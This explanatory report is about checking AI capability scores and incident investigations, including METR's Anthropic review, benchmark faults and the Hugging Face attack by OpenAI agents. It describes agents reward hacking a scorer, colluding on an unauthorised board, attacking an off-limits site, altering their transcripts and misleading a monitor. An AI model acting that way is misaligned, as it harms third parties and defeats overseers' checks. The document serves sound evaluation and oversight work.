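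METR saw internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. That is about half a year of one person's work, which is a lot by the standards of the field but not much for a company of Anthropic's size.

METR has evaluated models for Anthropic and its competitors for years and is now an embedded assessor at OpenAI, so it depends on developers as a group for future work more than on Anthropic alone. One member of the team was in job talks with Anthropic, which is the weakest point in METR's answers.

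METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A benchmark index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

The access proved useful in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator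 implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but it made Anthropic sound more certain than it was, and only someone with the private version could have noticed. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR had good access and was reasonably independent, but readers can check very little of its reasoning, so they can rely on the "twice as fast" estimate about as far as they trust METR's judgement. Anyone who cites it should call it METR's estimate, give the range and mention the redactions. METR published two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but the timing doesn't help to settle which way any bias would run, because faster progress may have attracted some investors while alarming people worried about safety.

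### Who checks the evaluator

Nobody routinely checks evaluators. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, recommends that evaluators form professional associations that vet applicants, investigate complaints and can expel members. Doctors and accountants have such associations, but AI evaluators so far have the forum, which has written a standard, and the European AI Office's draft scoring system, which is not yet in force.

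Some outside checks exist, but they are narrow. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* gives the results of an independent auditor's examination of the security controls on the platform METR uses to run evaluations. A Type 1 report covers whether an organisation's controls were suitably designed on a particular date. It can help a developer judge whether to trust METR with secrets, but not whether METR's findings are correct.

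METR's planned review of AISI, which AISI requested after the Mythos 5 incident, would be a much more direct check. METR is one of the few organisations that know how such tests work. But it lists AISI as a partner and runs similar tests itself, so it has an interest in how strictly people judge evaluators. The six questions therefore apply to METR as well, with AISI in the developer's place. A good review would state whether AISI could edit the review, and whether METR saw the internal messages and monitoring records from the days of the test or only AISI's account of them.

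As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published the review. Until it does, the public account of AISI's mistakes comes mainly from AISI and the two companies whose models were involved.

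## Checking a capability score

An independent evaluator with good access can still publish a wrong score. Capability tests have several well-known faults, and most of them push the score in a predictable direction. A checker who finds such a fault can often tell whether a claim is too strong or too weak, even if they can't correct the score.

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
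| Weak harness or small budget | Lowers it | Runs stop at the limit, or the success rate is still rising at the largest budget |
| Reward hacking | Raises it | Transcripts show the model reading hidden answers or exploiting the scoring |
| Refusals | Lowers it | Transcripts end in a refusal or an oddly thin answer |
| Contamination | Raises it | The model does much better on old public questions than on new private ones |
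| Faulty tasks or answer keys | Usually lowers it | Strong models fail the same item, or agree on a "wrong" answer |
| Reporting the best of several attempts | Raises it | The number of attempts is missing, or differs between the models compared |

A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, which the next section deals with.

### Harness and budget

An agent works on a task until it finishes, gives up or runs out of tokens, turns or time. Most scores count a run that hits a limit as a failure, even if the model was close to an answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On one problem, Claude Opus 5.5 kept hitting its output limit and produced no valid answer when it had web access. It solved the same problem without web access, so the failure is weak evidence about its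 ability in physics.

AISI and Irregular tested how much the token budget matters by giving models a far larger one than usual on their private cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60. That is cheap for a single important task, but it adds up over many tasks and repeated runs.

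OpenAI cites an improvement of up to 59% in AISI's cyber ranges. This is the largest gain, not the average, and it could be either a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If a model completed 10 of a range's 32 steps with the smaller budget, a relative gain of 59% would take it to about 16 steps, while a gain of 59 percentage points would take it to about 29. The relative reading is more likely, but anyone who repeats the figure should check which is meant.

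A larger token budget raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and compared the usual published budget with a larger one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added an average of 11.9 percentage points. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7, though the gains varied widely between models and the test used only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing.

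The measured gain from extra computing also depends on the starting token budget. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points, because evaluators already allow up to about 7.3 million tokens and the researchers raised this to 10 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on software engineering tasks, including TerminalBench, but starts from 1 million tokens. Quoting either figure without the budgets could make extra computing look very important or nearly useless.

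A small token budget especially distorts time horizons, because longer tasks need more tokens and are cut off first. AISI estimated the length of cyber task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the estimated trend over the past year about 60% steeper, so the budget affects claims about how fast AI is improving as well as claims about one model.

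The best evidence that a budget was large enough is that success stopped rising as the budget increased. Even that isn't conclusive, because a poor harness can make a model get stuck. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which replaces older parts of a long session with a summary so the model can keep working. More tokens would have helped less without compaction.

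A badly configured copy of the model can also score too low. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), recommends running a small trial before the main test, comparing the results with published scores, and investigating any large difference.

### Reward hacking

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much reward hacking can inflate an estimate. The model's successes at first gave an estimated time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some came from reward hacking, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded those, according to OpenAI.

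Finding these runs takes a lot of work. METR normally runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. An evaluator that looked only at the final scores would miss almost all of this.

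Even after the evaluator has found the cheating, it has to decide how to score it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same type of harness. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

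| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each of these treatments has a drawback. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly without the shortcut. Leaving them out seems fairer, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

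METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A headline with "11 hours" or "270 hours" could quote METR correctly and still misrepresent what it found. A report is more useful if it gives the number of successes the evaluator disqualified, and the score with and without them, than if it just says the evaluator checked for cheating. If a report on a recent agent doesn't mention reward hacking, the score may well be too high.

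### Refusals

Safeguards can stop a model from doing a task it is able to do. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60, fails 20 and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures, and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. The 60% figure is right for a claim about how the released product will perform for ordinary users. For a claim about the model's underlying ability, 75% is probably closer, but it could be too high if the model refused mostly the harder tasks. Running the 20 refused tasks on a version without safeguards would show whether it is.

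Some refusals are easy to find by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that", but others are subtle, such as a vague answer to a question the model could have answered in detail. The International Network's guidance suggests scanning the transcripts with a language model and comparing its decisions with human ones on a sample. OpenAI wants reports to state how many results were affected.

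Checkers should not excuse every case in which a model declines to answer. When GPT-6 Astra took the physics test without web access, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible. It was wrong about the physics, and Chandra and colleagues rightly counted both as failures.

### Contamination

Contamination happens when a model has already seen the test questions or answers, usually in training data, or can look them up during the test. The score then partly measures memory or searching. Private, newly written questions are the best protection. On older tests, a checker can look for a large gap between scores on public and private questions, or ask whether the evaluator tested the model's ability to reproduce details of a task before solving it.

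Chandra and colleagues tested each agent with and without web search. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with search and 46 without, while Opus 5.5 solved 46 both times. They infer that the leading models have memorised much of the literature in theoretical physics. Knowing the literature well is not cheating for a physicist, and it would be contamination in the models only if they had learned the answers to these particular problems.

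The researchers know of no answers that were public at the time, but they could not rule out a leak because some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. One solution was published after the experiments, so anyone who repeats the test with a newer model will have to allow for that, and the issue will grow as more solutions are published.

### Faulty tasks and answer keys

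When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's answers, several looked wrong. They went back to the experts who had written the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these, only one of Astra's answers still counted as wrong, and its final score was 98%.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that gets everything right will normally score about 95%, and a weaker model may score higher by making the same mistakes as the key. The same errors barely affect the score of a model that solves only a fifth of the questions. Scores in the 90s therefore depend as much on the quality of the test as on the model.

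If evaluators recheck only the answers they marked wrong, they bias the score upward, because corrections can only raise it. They should also recheck some of the answers they marked right, and rescore every model with the corrected key. The best sign of a faulty question is probably that several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key.

Unclear questions cause similar trouble. An automated analysis after the final runs found two physics problems that did not fully specify their conventions, so the researchers accepted the different choices the agents had made. They also say the one problem that no agent solved involves "some play on the terms" in the prompt. In software tests, common faults include missing files and scoring rules that require details not given in the task. Some faults raise scores instead, such as an answer file left where the model can find it.

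A grader can mark answers incorrectly even when the answer key is correct. Chandra and colleagues asked for numerical answers so that they wouldn't need a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. If a test needs an AI grader, the evaluator should report how often that grader agreed with human graders.

### Reporting the best of several attempts

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, it has a 67% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. Researchers call the second measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A reader who mistakes it for the success rate on one attempt will badly overestimate the model. Another common method, majority voting, takes the answer the model gives most often. The same kind of choice determined whether Google DeepMind's score, mentioned earlier, was 0.15 or 0.72.

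McFadyen and colleagues allowed models up to 999 submissions in a run and gave credit if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by an average of 17.3 points compared with counting only the first submission. The gain was 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. That feedback relied on the correct answers, which a real user usually doesn't have. In the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks when the researchers counted only the first or last submission.

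It is fair to count a model's best attempt only if someone could recognise which attempt that was. A hacker knows when an attack has worked, and a programmer can often run tests, so one success in ten attempts may be quite useful to them. But a patient who receives ten different medical answers cannot easily pick out the correct one.

Selection can also happen before the final test. An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the one that scored best on the test questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends adjusting prompts on one set of questions and reporting the score on a second set that the evaluator did not look at while adjusting them.

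Unpublished test results are much harder for an outsider to detect. One clue is a benchmark that a developer reported for its previous model but not for its new one. The developer may have an innocent reason, such as the test having become too easy, but the omission is worth asking about.

### Standard error and confidence intervals

A score can be free of all these faults and still be slightly wrong by chance. A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and a model may answer the same question differently on another day. The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary for such reasons. For a test where each answer is right or wrong, the usual formula is:

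standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. If an evaluator gives a model 198 questions and it gets 84% right, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 198), or about 0.026 (2.6 percentage points).

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. Here that is 5.1 points, so the interval runs from about 79% to 89%. If many evaluators repeated the test with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's true average.

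Now suppose the developer says the model scored 88%. This is inside the interval, so it is not clearly different from 84%. The developer's score has its own standard error, about 2.3 points if it also comes from one run of 198 questions. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.6² + 2.3²), or about 3.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of 4 points or more about a quarter of the time, so the evidence is too weak to show whether the developer exaggerated.

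A checker who has the individual answers can do better, if both parties used the same questions. A score of 84% is about 166 correct answers and 88% is about 174, a difference of eight. If the developer's run got eight questions right that the evaluator's run got wrong, and never the reverse, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the developer's run got 20 questions right that the evaluator's run got wrong, and the reverse happened on 12, chance could easily explain the same difference.

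The same check applies to the physics results. With web access, GPT-6 Astra scored 49 and Opus 5.5 scored 46. Astra solved every problem that Opus solved, plus three more. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least this one-sided would happen by chance about one time in four, so the scores are poor evidence that Astra is better. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once on each version of the test, and they warn readers that this makes the results uncertain.

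Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Asking the same questions repeatedly averages out the model's inconsistency, but those questions may still happen to suit it. The simple formula works badly for very high or low scores. For a score of 49 out of 50, a better method gives an interval from about 90% to just under 100%. No confidence interval accounts for reward hacking or a wrong answer key unless the evaluator has dealt with them first.

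### Epoch AI's comparison of GPQA scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used this kind of calculation to check whether developers exaggerate their scores. It compared developers' published scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own tests. For each of eight developers, it used the best model it had tested on GPQA Diamond.

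Epoch ran a z-test for each model, subtracting its own score from the published one and dividing the result by the standard error of its own score. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the published score came from the same distribution as Epoch's. Researchers usually call a gap significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error (points) | p-value |
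|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the gaps is significant. Epoch concludes that most published scores agree closely with its own, which suggests that systematic exaggeration is rare. It also looked for signs that developers had raised their scores by majority voting and found none.

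This is good evidence against large exaggeration on this benchmark, but the standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the test could not have reliably detected a published score that was less than about 4 to 6 points too high. Six of the eight published scores are above Epoch's. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. Without Mistral, the published scores average about 1.1 points above Epoch's, which could be due to chance or slightly better elicitation by the developers.

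The z-test is also a rough check. It doesn't account for chance variation in the developer's own score, which makes a false alarm more likely. But both scores come from the same 198 questions, so luck in the choice of questions should affect them alike, and Epoch's standard errors probably overstate the uncertainty in the gap.

Epoch acknowledges that the comparison covers one model per developer and one benchmark, and that a systematic error in its own tests would go unnoticed. GPQA is an easy case because multiple-choice questions leave little room for differences in harness, budget or scoring. Developers' scores could match Epoch's on GPQA and still differ greatly on long agent tasks. The comparison includes no models released after 2025, so it covers none of the current flagship models.

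### FrontierMath and o3

When the set-up is less simple, a developer's score and an outside one can be far apart, as they were on FrontierMath. Epoch AI introduced this benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems in November 2024, when the best models solved under 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 25%. The result attracted a lot of attention because the problems were supposed to be private and far beyond existing models.

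Epoch updated its paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Earlier versions had not mentioned this. An agreement had prevented Epoch from disclosing the relationship until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. In January 2025 one of Epoch's leaders admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Meyer (2025) reported on the criticism in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

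OpenAI's ownership of the questions and access to them were a bigger problem than its funding. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 questions, and had access to the questions and solutions except for a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. A holdout set is kept back so that nobody can train a model on it. The holdout did not exist when OpenAI announced its score. Elliot Glazer, who led the project, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout.

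OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and said it had not used them to guide o3's development at all. It may well have kept that promise, but outsiders could not check. Even without training on the problems, a developer that can see them can choose the version of a model that does best on them.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch tested it within days. It scored about 10%, 15 points below OpenAI's score. That gap is too large to attribute to chance. If OpenAI's score came from 180 questions and Epoch's from 290, as Epoch thought likely, the standard error of the difference is about 3.7 points, so the gap is about four standard errors.

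Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness, more computing, or an earlier and smaller set of questions. The computing explanation had good support. When OpenAI announced the 25%, its research chief, Mark Chen, said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's chart also showed a lower figure close to Epoch's later result. McFadyen and colleagues found an average gain of 11.7 points from a larger budget. They tested other models on only 12 problems, but their result suggests that computing could account for much of a gap this size.

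The model had changed as well. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different benchmark, said the released o3 was a different model and that all its versions used less computing power than the one it had tested. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use. How much each of these differences contributed is not publicly known.

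Critics in January mostly worried about contamination, but the later score gives little evidence of it. A model that had memorised the answers would probably have scored higher than 10%. This doesn't rule out contamination in the December version, which was a different model, and Epoch's April test still included many questions that OpenAI owned. A comparison on the 50 holdout questions would be a better test, though not a very sensitive one, because the standard error at a score of 25% would be about 6 points.

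OpenAI's figure may have been accurate for the system it tested, but it was a mistake to read it as the score of the o3 that customers would get. A fair version of the claim would have been that an unreleased version of o3, using a large amount of computing, scored about 25% in OpenAI's own test on a benchmark that OpenAI had funded and mostly had access to.

### When to say "can" or "cannot"

To say that a model can do a task, a checker needs at least one success, confirmed by reading the transcript. The model must have done the task as intended, without finding the answer in a file or online, and the task must be hard to pass by guessing. One such success proves only that the model can do the task sometimes, so the claim should include the success rate. Succeeding once in 50 attempts may be enough to make a model dangerous for hacking but too unreliable for accounting.

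A claim about a whole type of task needs successes across many different tasks. GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In METR's data on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The claim "GPT-5 can do two-hour tasks" would therefore be wrong for many of them, and rerunning the test would not change that.

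Showing that a model cannot do a task takes much more evidence than showing that it can. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. It takes about 60 straight failures to bring that limit down to 5%. The evaluator also has to show that the task is solvable, preferably by having a person solve it in the same environment, and that refusals did not cause the failures. Results should also have stopped improving with a larger token budget or a better harness. AISI found that no model could complete its cyber range The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that none could complete it.

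Few tests meet all these conditions, so evaluators often have to rely on other evidence for negative claims. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but a checker should not present it as a measurement. For most failed tests, the accurate wording is that the model did not complete the task in a stated number of attempts, with a stated harness and budget.

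## Checking a report of what a model did

A statement such as "the model deceived its testers" is harder to check than a score. The checker has to establish that the model produced something false, that it aimed the falsehood at the testers, and that it meant to mislead them. A transcript can often show the first, but the other two need more evidence. Reports often present all three as one finding.

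The work goes roughly in this order:

1. Get the full transcripts, including the model's reasoning. An excerpt can show that something happened, but often not what led up to it.
2. Find out who selected the transcripts, and how.
3. Read the instructions the model received. A model that broke a clear rule behaved differently from one that nobody gave a rule.
4. Compare the transcripts with records the model could not alter, such as another company's logs.
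5. Run the model again from the same point with one condition changed.
6. Write down what happened separately from any conclusion about what the model intended.

Few checkers can do all of this. One of the best-documented attempts is the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. It intended each agent to work alone, but many found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

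Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Much of this traffic was about how to cheat the benchmark's automated scorer, and the attack grew out of that effort.

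The terms of the investigation affect how far a reader can rely on it:

| Term | Details | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Six days on site | The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice | Raises it, because they could correct earlier mistakes, though they still left some of their analysis unread |
| Seven agreed questions | Which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark contributed | Raises it for those questions only; OpenAI's safeguards and its response were out of scope |
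| No payment | The investigators accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 | Raises it a little, since they had no fee to protect but did depend on OpenAI for their tools |
| OpenAI's redaction right | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Lowers it, though the investigators state that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those they mention |
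| About 1,300 transcripts | These included the agents' unedited reasoning | Raises it considerably, because outsiders rarely see this material |
| No access to the main model | OpenAI had deactivated it and says its own researchers could not use it either | Lowers it for any explanation of why the agents acted as they did |

OpenAI also limited direct quotation. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 word for word. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. Anyone quoting the report should keep the paraphrases distinct from direct quotations, because the investigators were not always sure what the original passages meant.

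### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

On the first visit, OpenAI provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. Its staff had found them by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. This makes sense for finding the agents that broke in, but it can miss agents that organised the work or did something else entirely, so it is a poor way to learn what the whole group did.

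The investigators asked for a broader set. OpenAI said assembling one would take substantial extra time and chose to go ahead with the existing transcripts, so on their second visit the investigators tested how much was missing. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the agent for only three.

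Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen, then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for authors the search had missed. So about 70% of the relevant activity was absent from the transcripts the investigators were studying.

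OpenAI then invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had simply searched for every agent that used the main message board in the relevant week. The investigators drew a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that posted them, found a likely author for six more, and could not trace the last one. They concluded that agents in the larger set posted well over 95% of the messages. The transcripts cover only a little over 90% of the activity, because some end early or lost a stretch when an agent's environment reset.

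Finding the author of 99 out of 100 messages gives a 95% confidence interval from about 94.6% to just under 100%, so "well over 95%" is a slightly stronger claim than the sample alone supports. The rows of the investigators' results table also add up to 101, presumably because they counted one message twice. Neither problem changes the conclusion that the second set was nearly complete and the first was not.

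Other checkers could use this method wherever a second record of the same events exists, such as emails, payments or requests to a server. They would take a random sample from the second record and count how many of the items they can find in the transcripts. The method can't reveal agents that left no trace in the second record, and some of OpenAI's agents also communicated through other services. The investigators think those services carried a small minority of the communication.

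### What OpenAI told the agents

The agents were clearly told to use one specified weakness in each target program and warned that any other approach would fail. Many understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This makes the attack hard to explain as a misunderstanding. That explanation is more plausible for parts of the AISI incident, where some of the prompts were faulty.

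The tasks were partly responsible for the cheating. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had a lot of time to look for ways to cheat.

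These figures are not quite consistent, since 198 is only 22% of 898. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scorer checked only whether an agent had the right answer, so models may have passed some impossible tasks by using a forbidden method.

Agents also gave each other instructions once they reached the board. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed these instructions. The investigators did not test this, because training was outside the scope of their investigation.

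### Records the agents could alter

A transcript is normally the best evidence of what a model did, but these agents were trying to alter theirs. They thought the scorer would read the transcripts to check how they had found each answer. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the record of tool use did not match what the agent had done.

All the altered records that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no case of an agent using the technique to hide something important. The altered records therefore do little to weaken findings based on hundreds of transcripts and the message board, though they matter much more for a claim based on one transcript. The true number of altered records is probably higher than 96, because the search missed some by the agent that had started the board.

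If an agent altered the records perfectly, there would be nothing to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents would have needed many attempts to get from the crude tests to that level of skill, and that some of those attempts should have been visible. This argument is reasonable, but a second copy of the records on a system that no agent could reach would be stronger evidence.

The message board was not completely secure either. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it, agents had enough control of its host system that they could have deleted messages fairly easily. The investigators found earlier attempts by agents to delete messages, all unsuccessful, but had no transcripts from the later days to check.

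Hugging Face's account is useful because the company had no reason to protect OpenAI. It reported cutting off the agents on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. The investigators relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some of the technical details rather than establishing them independently.

Claims about the order of events need a separate check. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When they hid known times and tried to predict them, the typical error was 12 seconds. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates matched them well. But where an agent rarely saw a clock, an estimate could be wrong by hours, so a claim that one agent acted minutes before another may be unreliable.

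### Using a model to read the transcripts

Three people could not have read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to recheck the case, it suggested that the first might have been too critical.

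The investigators did not catch Sol lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. This is a bigger problem for the finding that agents very rarely reasoned about deceiving people than for a count of messages from a simple text search, which barely depends on Sol's judgement. The deception finding relies heavily on Sol recognising deception by copies of itself and of another OpenAI model. Results also depended on how the investigators defined a behaviour. One search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50%.

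Anthropic found a related weakness when it assessed its own incidents. It ran one of its automated monitors on the transcript in which Mythos 5 published malicious code on the public internet, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

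A checker who uses AI to read transcripts can run it twice, with and without the model's reasoning, and look closely at the cases where the answers differ. A second check using another developer's model would also be useful. People should also read a random sample of the transcripts, including some that the AI marked as harmless. Wijk and colleagues read some randomly chosen passages, but their analysis agents had picked out most of the passages they read. They say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI, which seems right.

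### How OpenAI's report compares

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It is 37 pages long, while the outside investigation's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two accounts agree on the main points, including which models took part, how the agents came to work together and why impossible tasks mattered.

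This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be, because both accounts rest largely on data that OpenAI held, and OpenAI drew partly on METR and Redwood's work. METR and Redwood did not verify OpenAI's report. They did not see it before it came out, and confirming it was not part of their job.

The accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI calls agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think most agents cared more about learning how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They had Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found that about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Wijk and colleagues warn that these motives were often hard to tell apart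 and that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully, so the two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis. OpenAI also describes agents that already had the right answer but carried on because of what they thought the scorer would check.

A smaller difference between the reports concerns login credentials. OpenAI reports that an agent shared 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, while according to the outside report, the agent quickly found and posted two that worked. Both could be true if the agent posted those two first, but a journalist citing either number would need to say which report it came from.

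OpenAI's report is the better source on causes and on the company's own mistakes, which the outsiders had agreed not to examine. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. It also admitted that an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed warnings.

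An admission like this is fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent one, though it could still be incomplete. OpenAI says CrowdStrike, a security company, was among the advisers that helped it validate its understanding of the incident, but outsiders cannot examine private advice as they could a published finding.

### Was the investigation independent?

Critics of embedded evaluation could object to this arrangement because OpenAI set the dates, assembled the data and supplied the model that analysed it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, and its comments on drafts led to changes in emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

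The investigation's choice of questions is probably a more serious problem than the redactions, because a reader could learn a great deal about the agents' misconduct but almost nothing about the company's. The investigation left out the warning signs in May, the days after 13 July when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems, and the question of whether the same agents had attacked anyone else for unrelated reasons.

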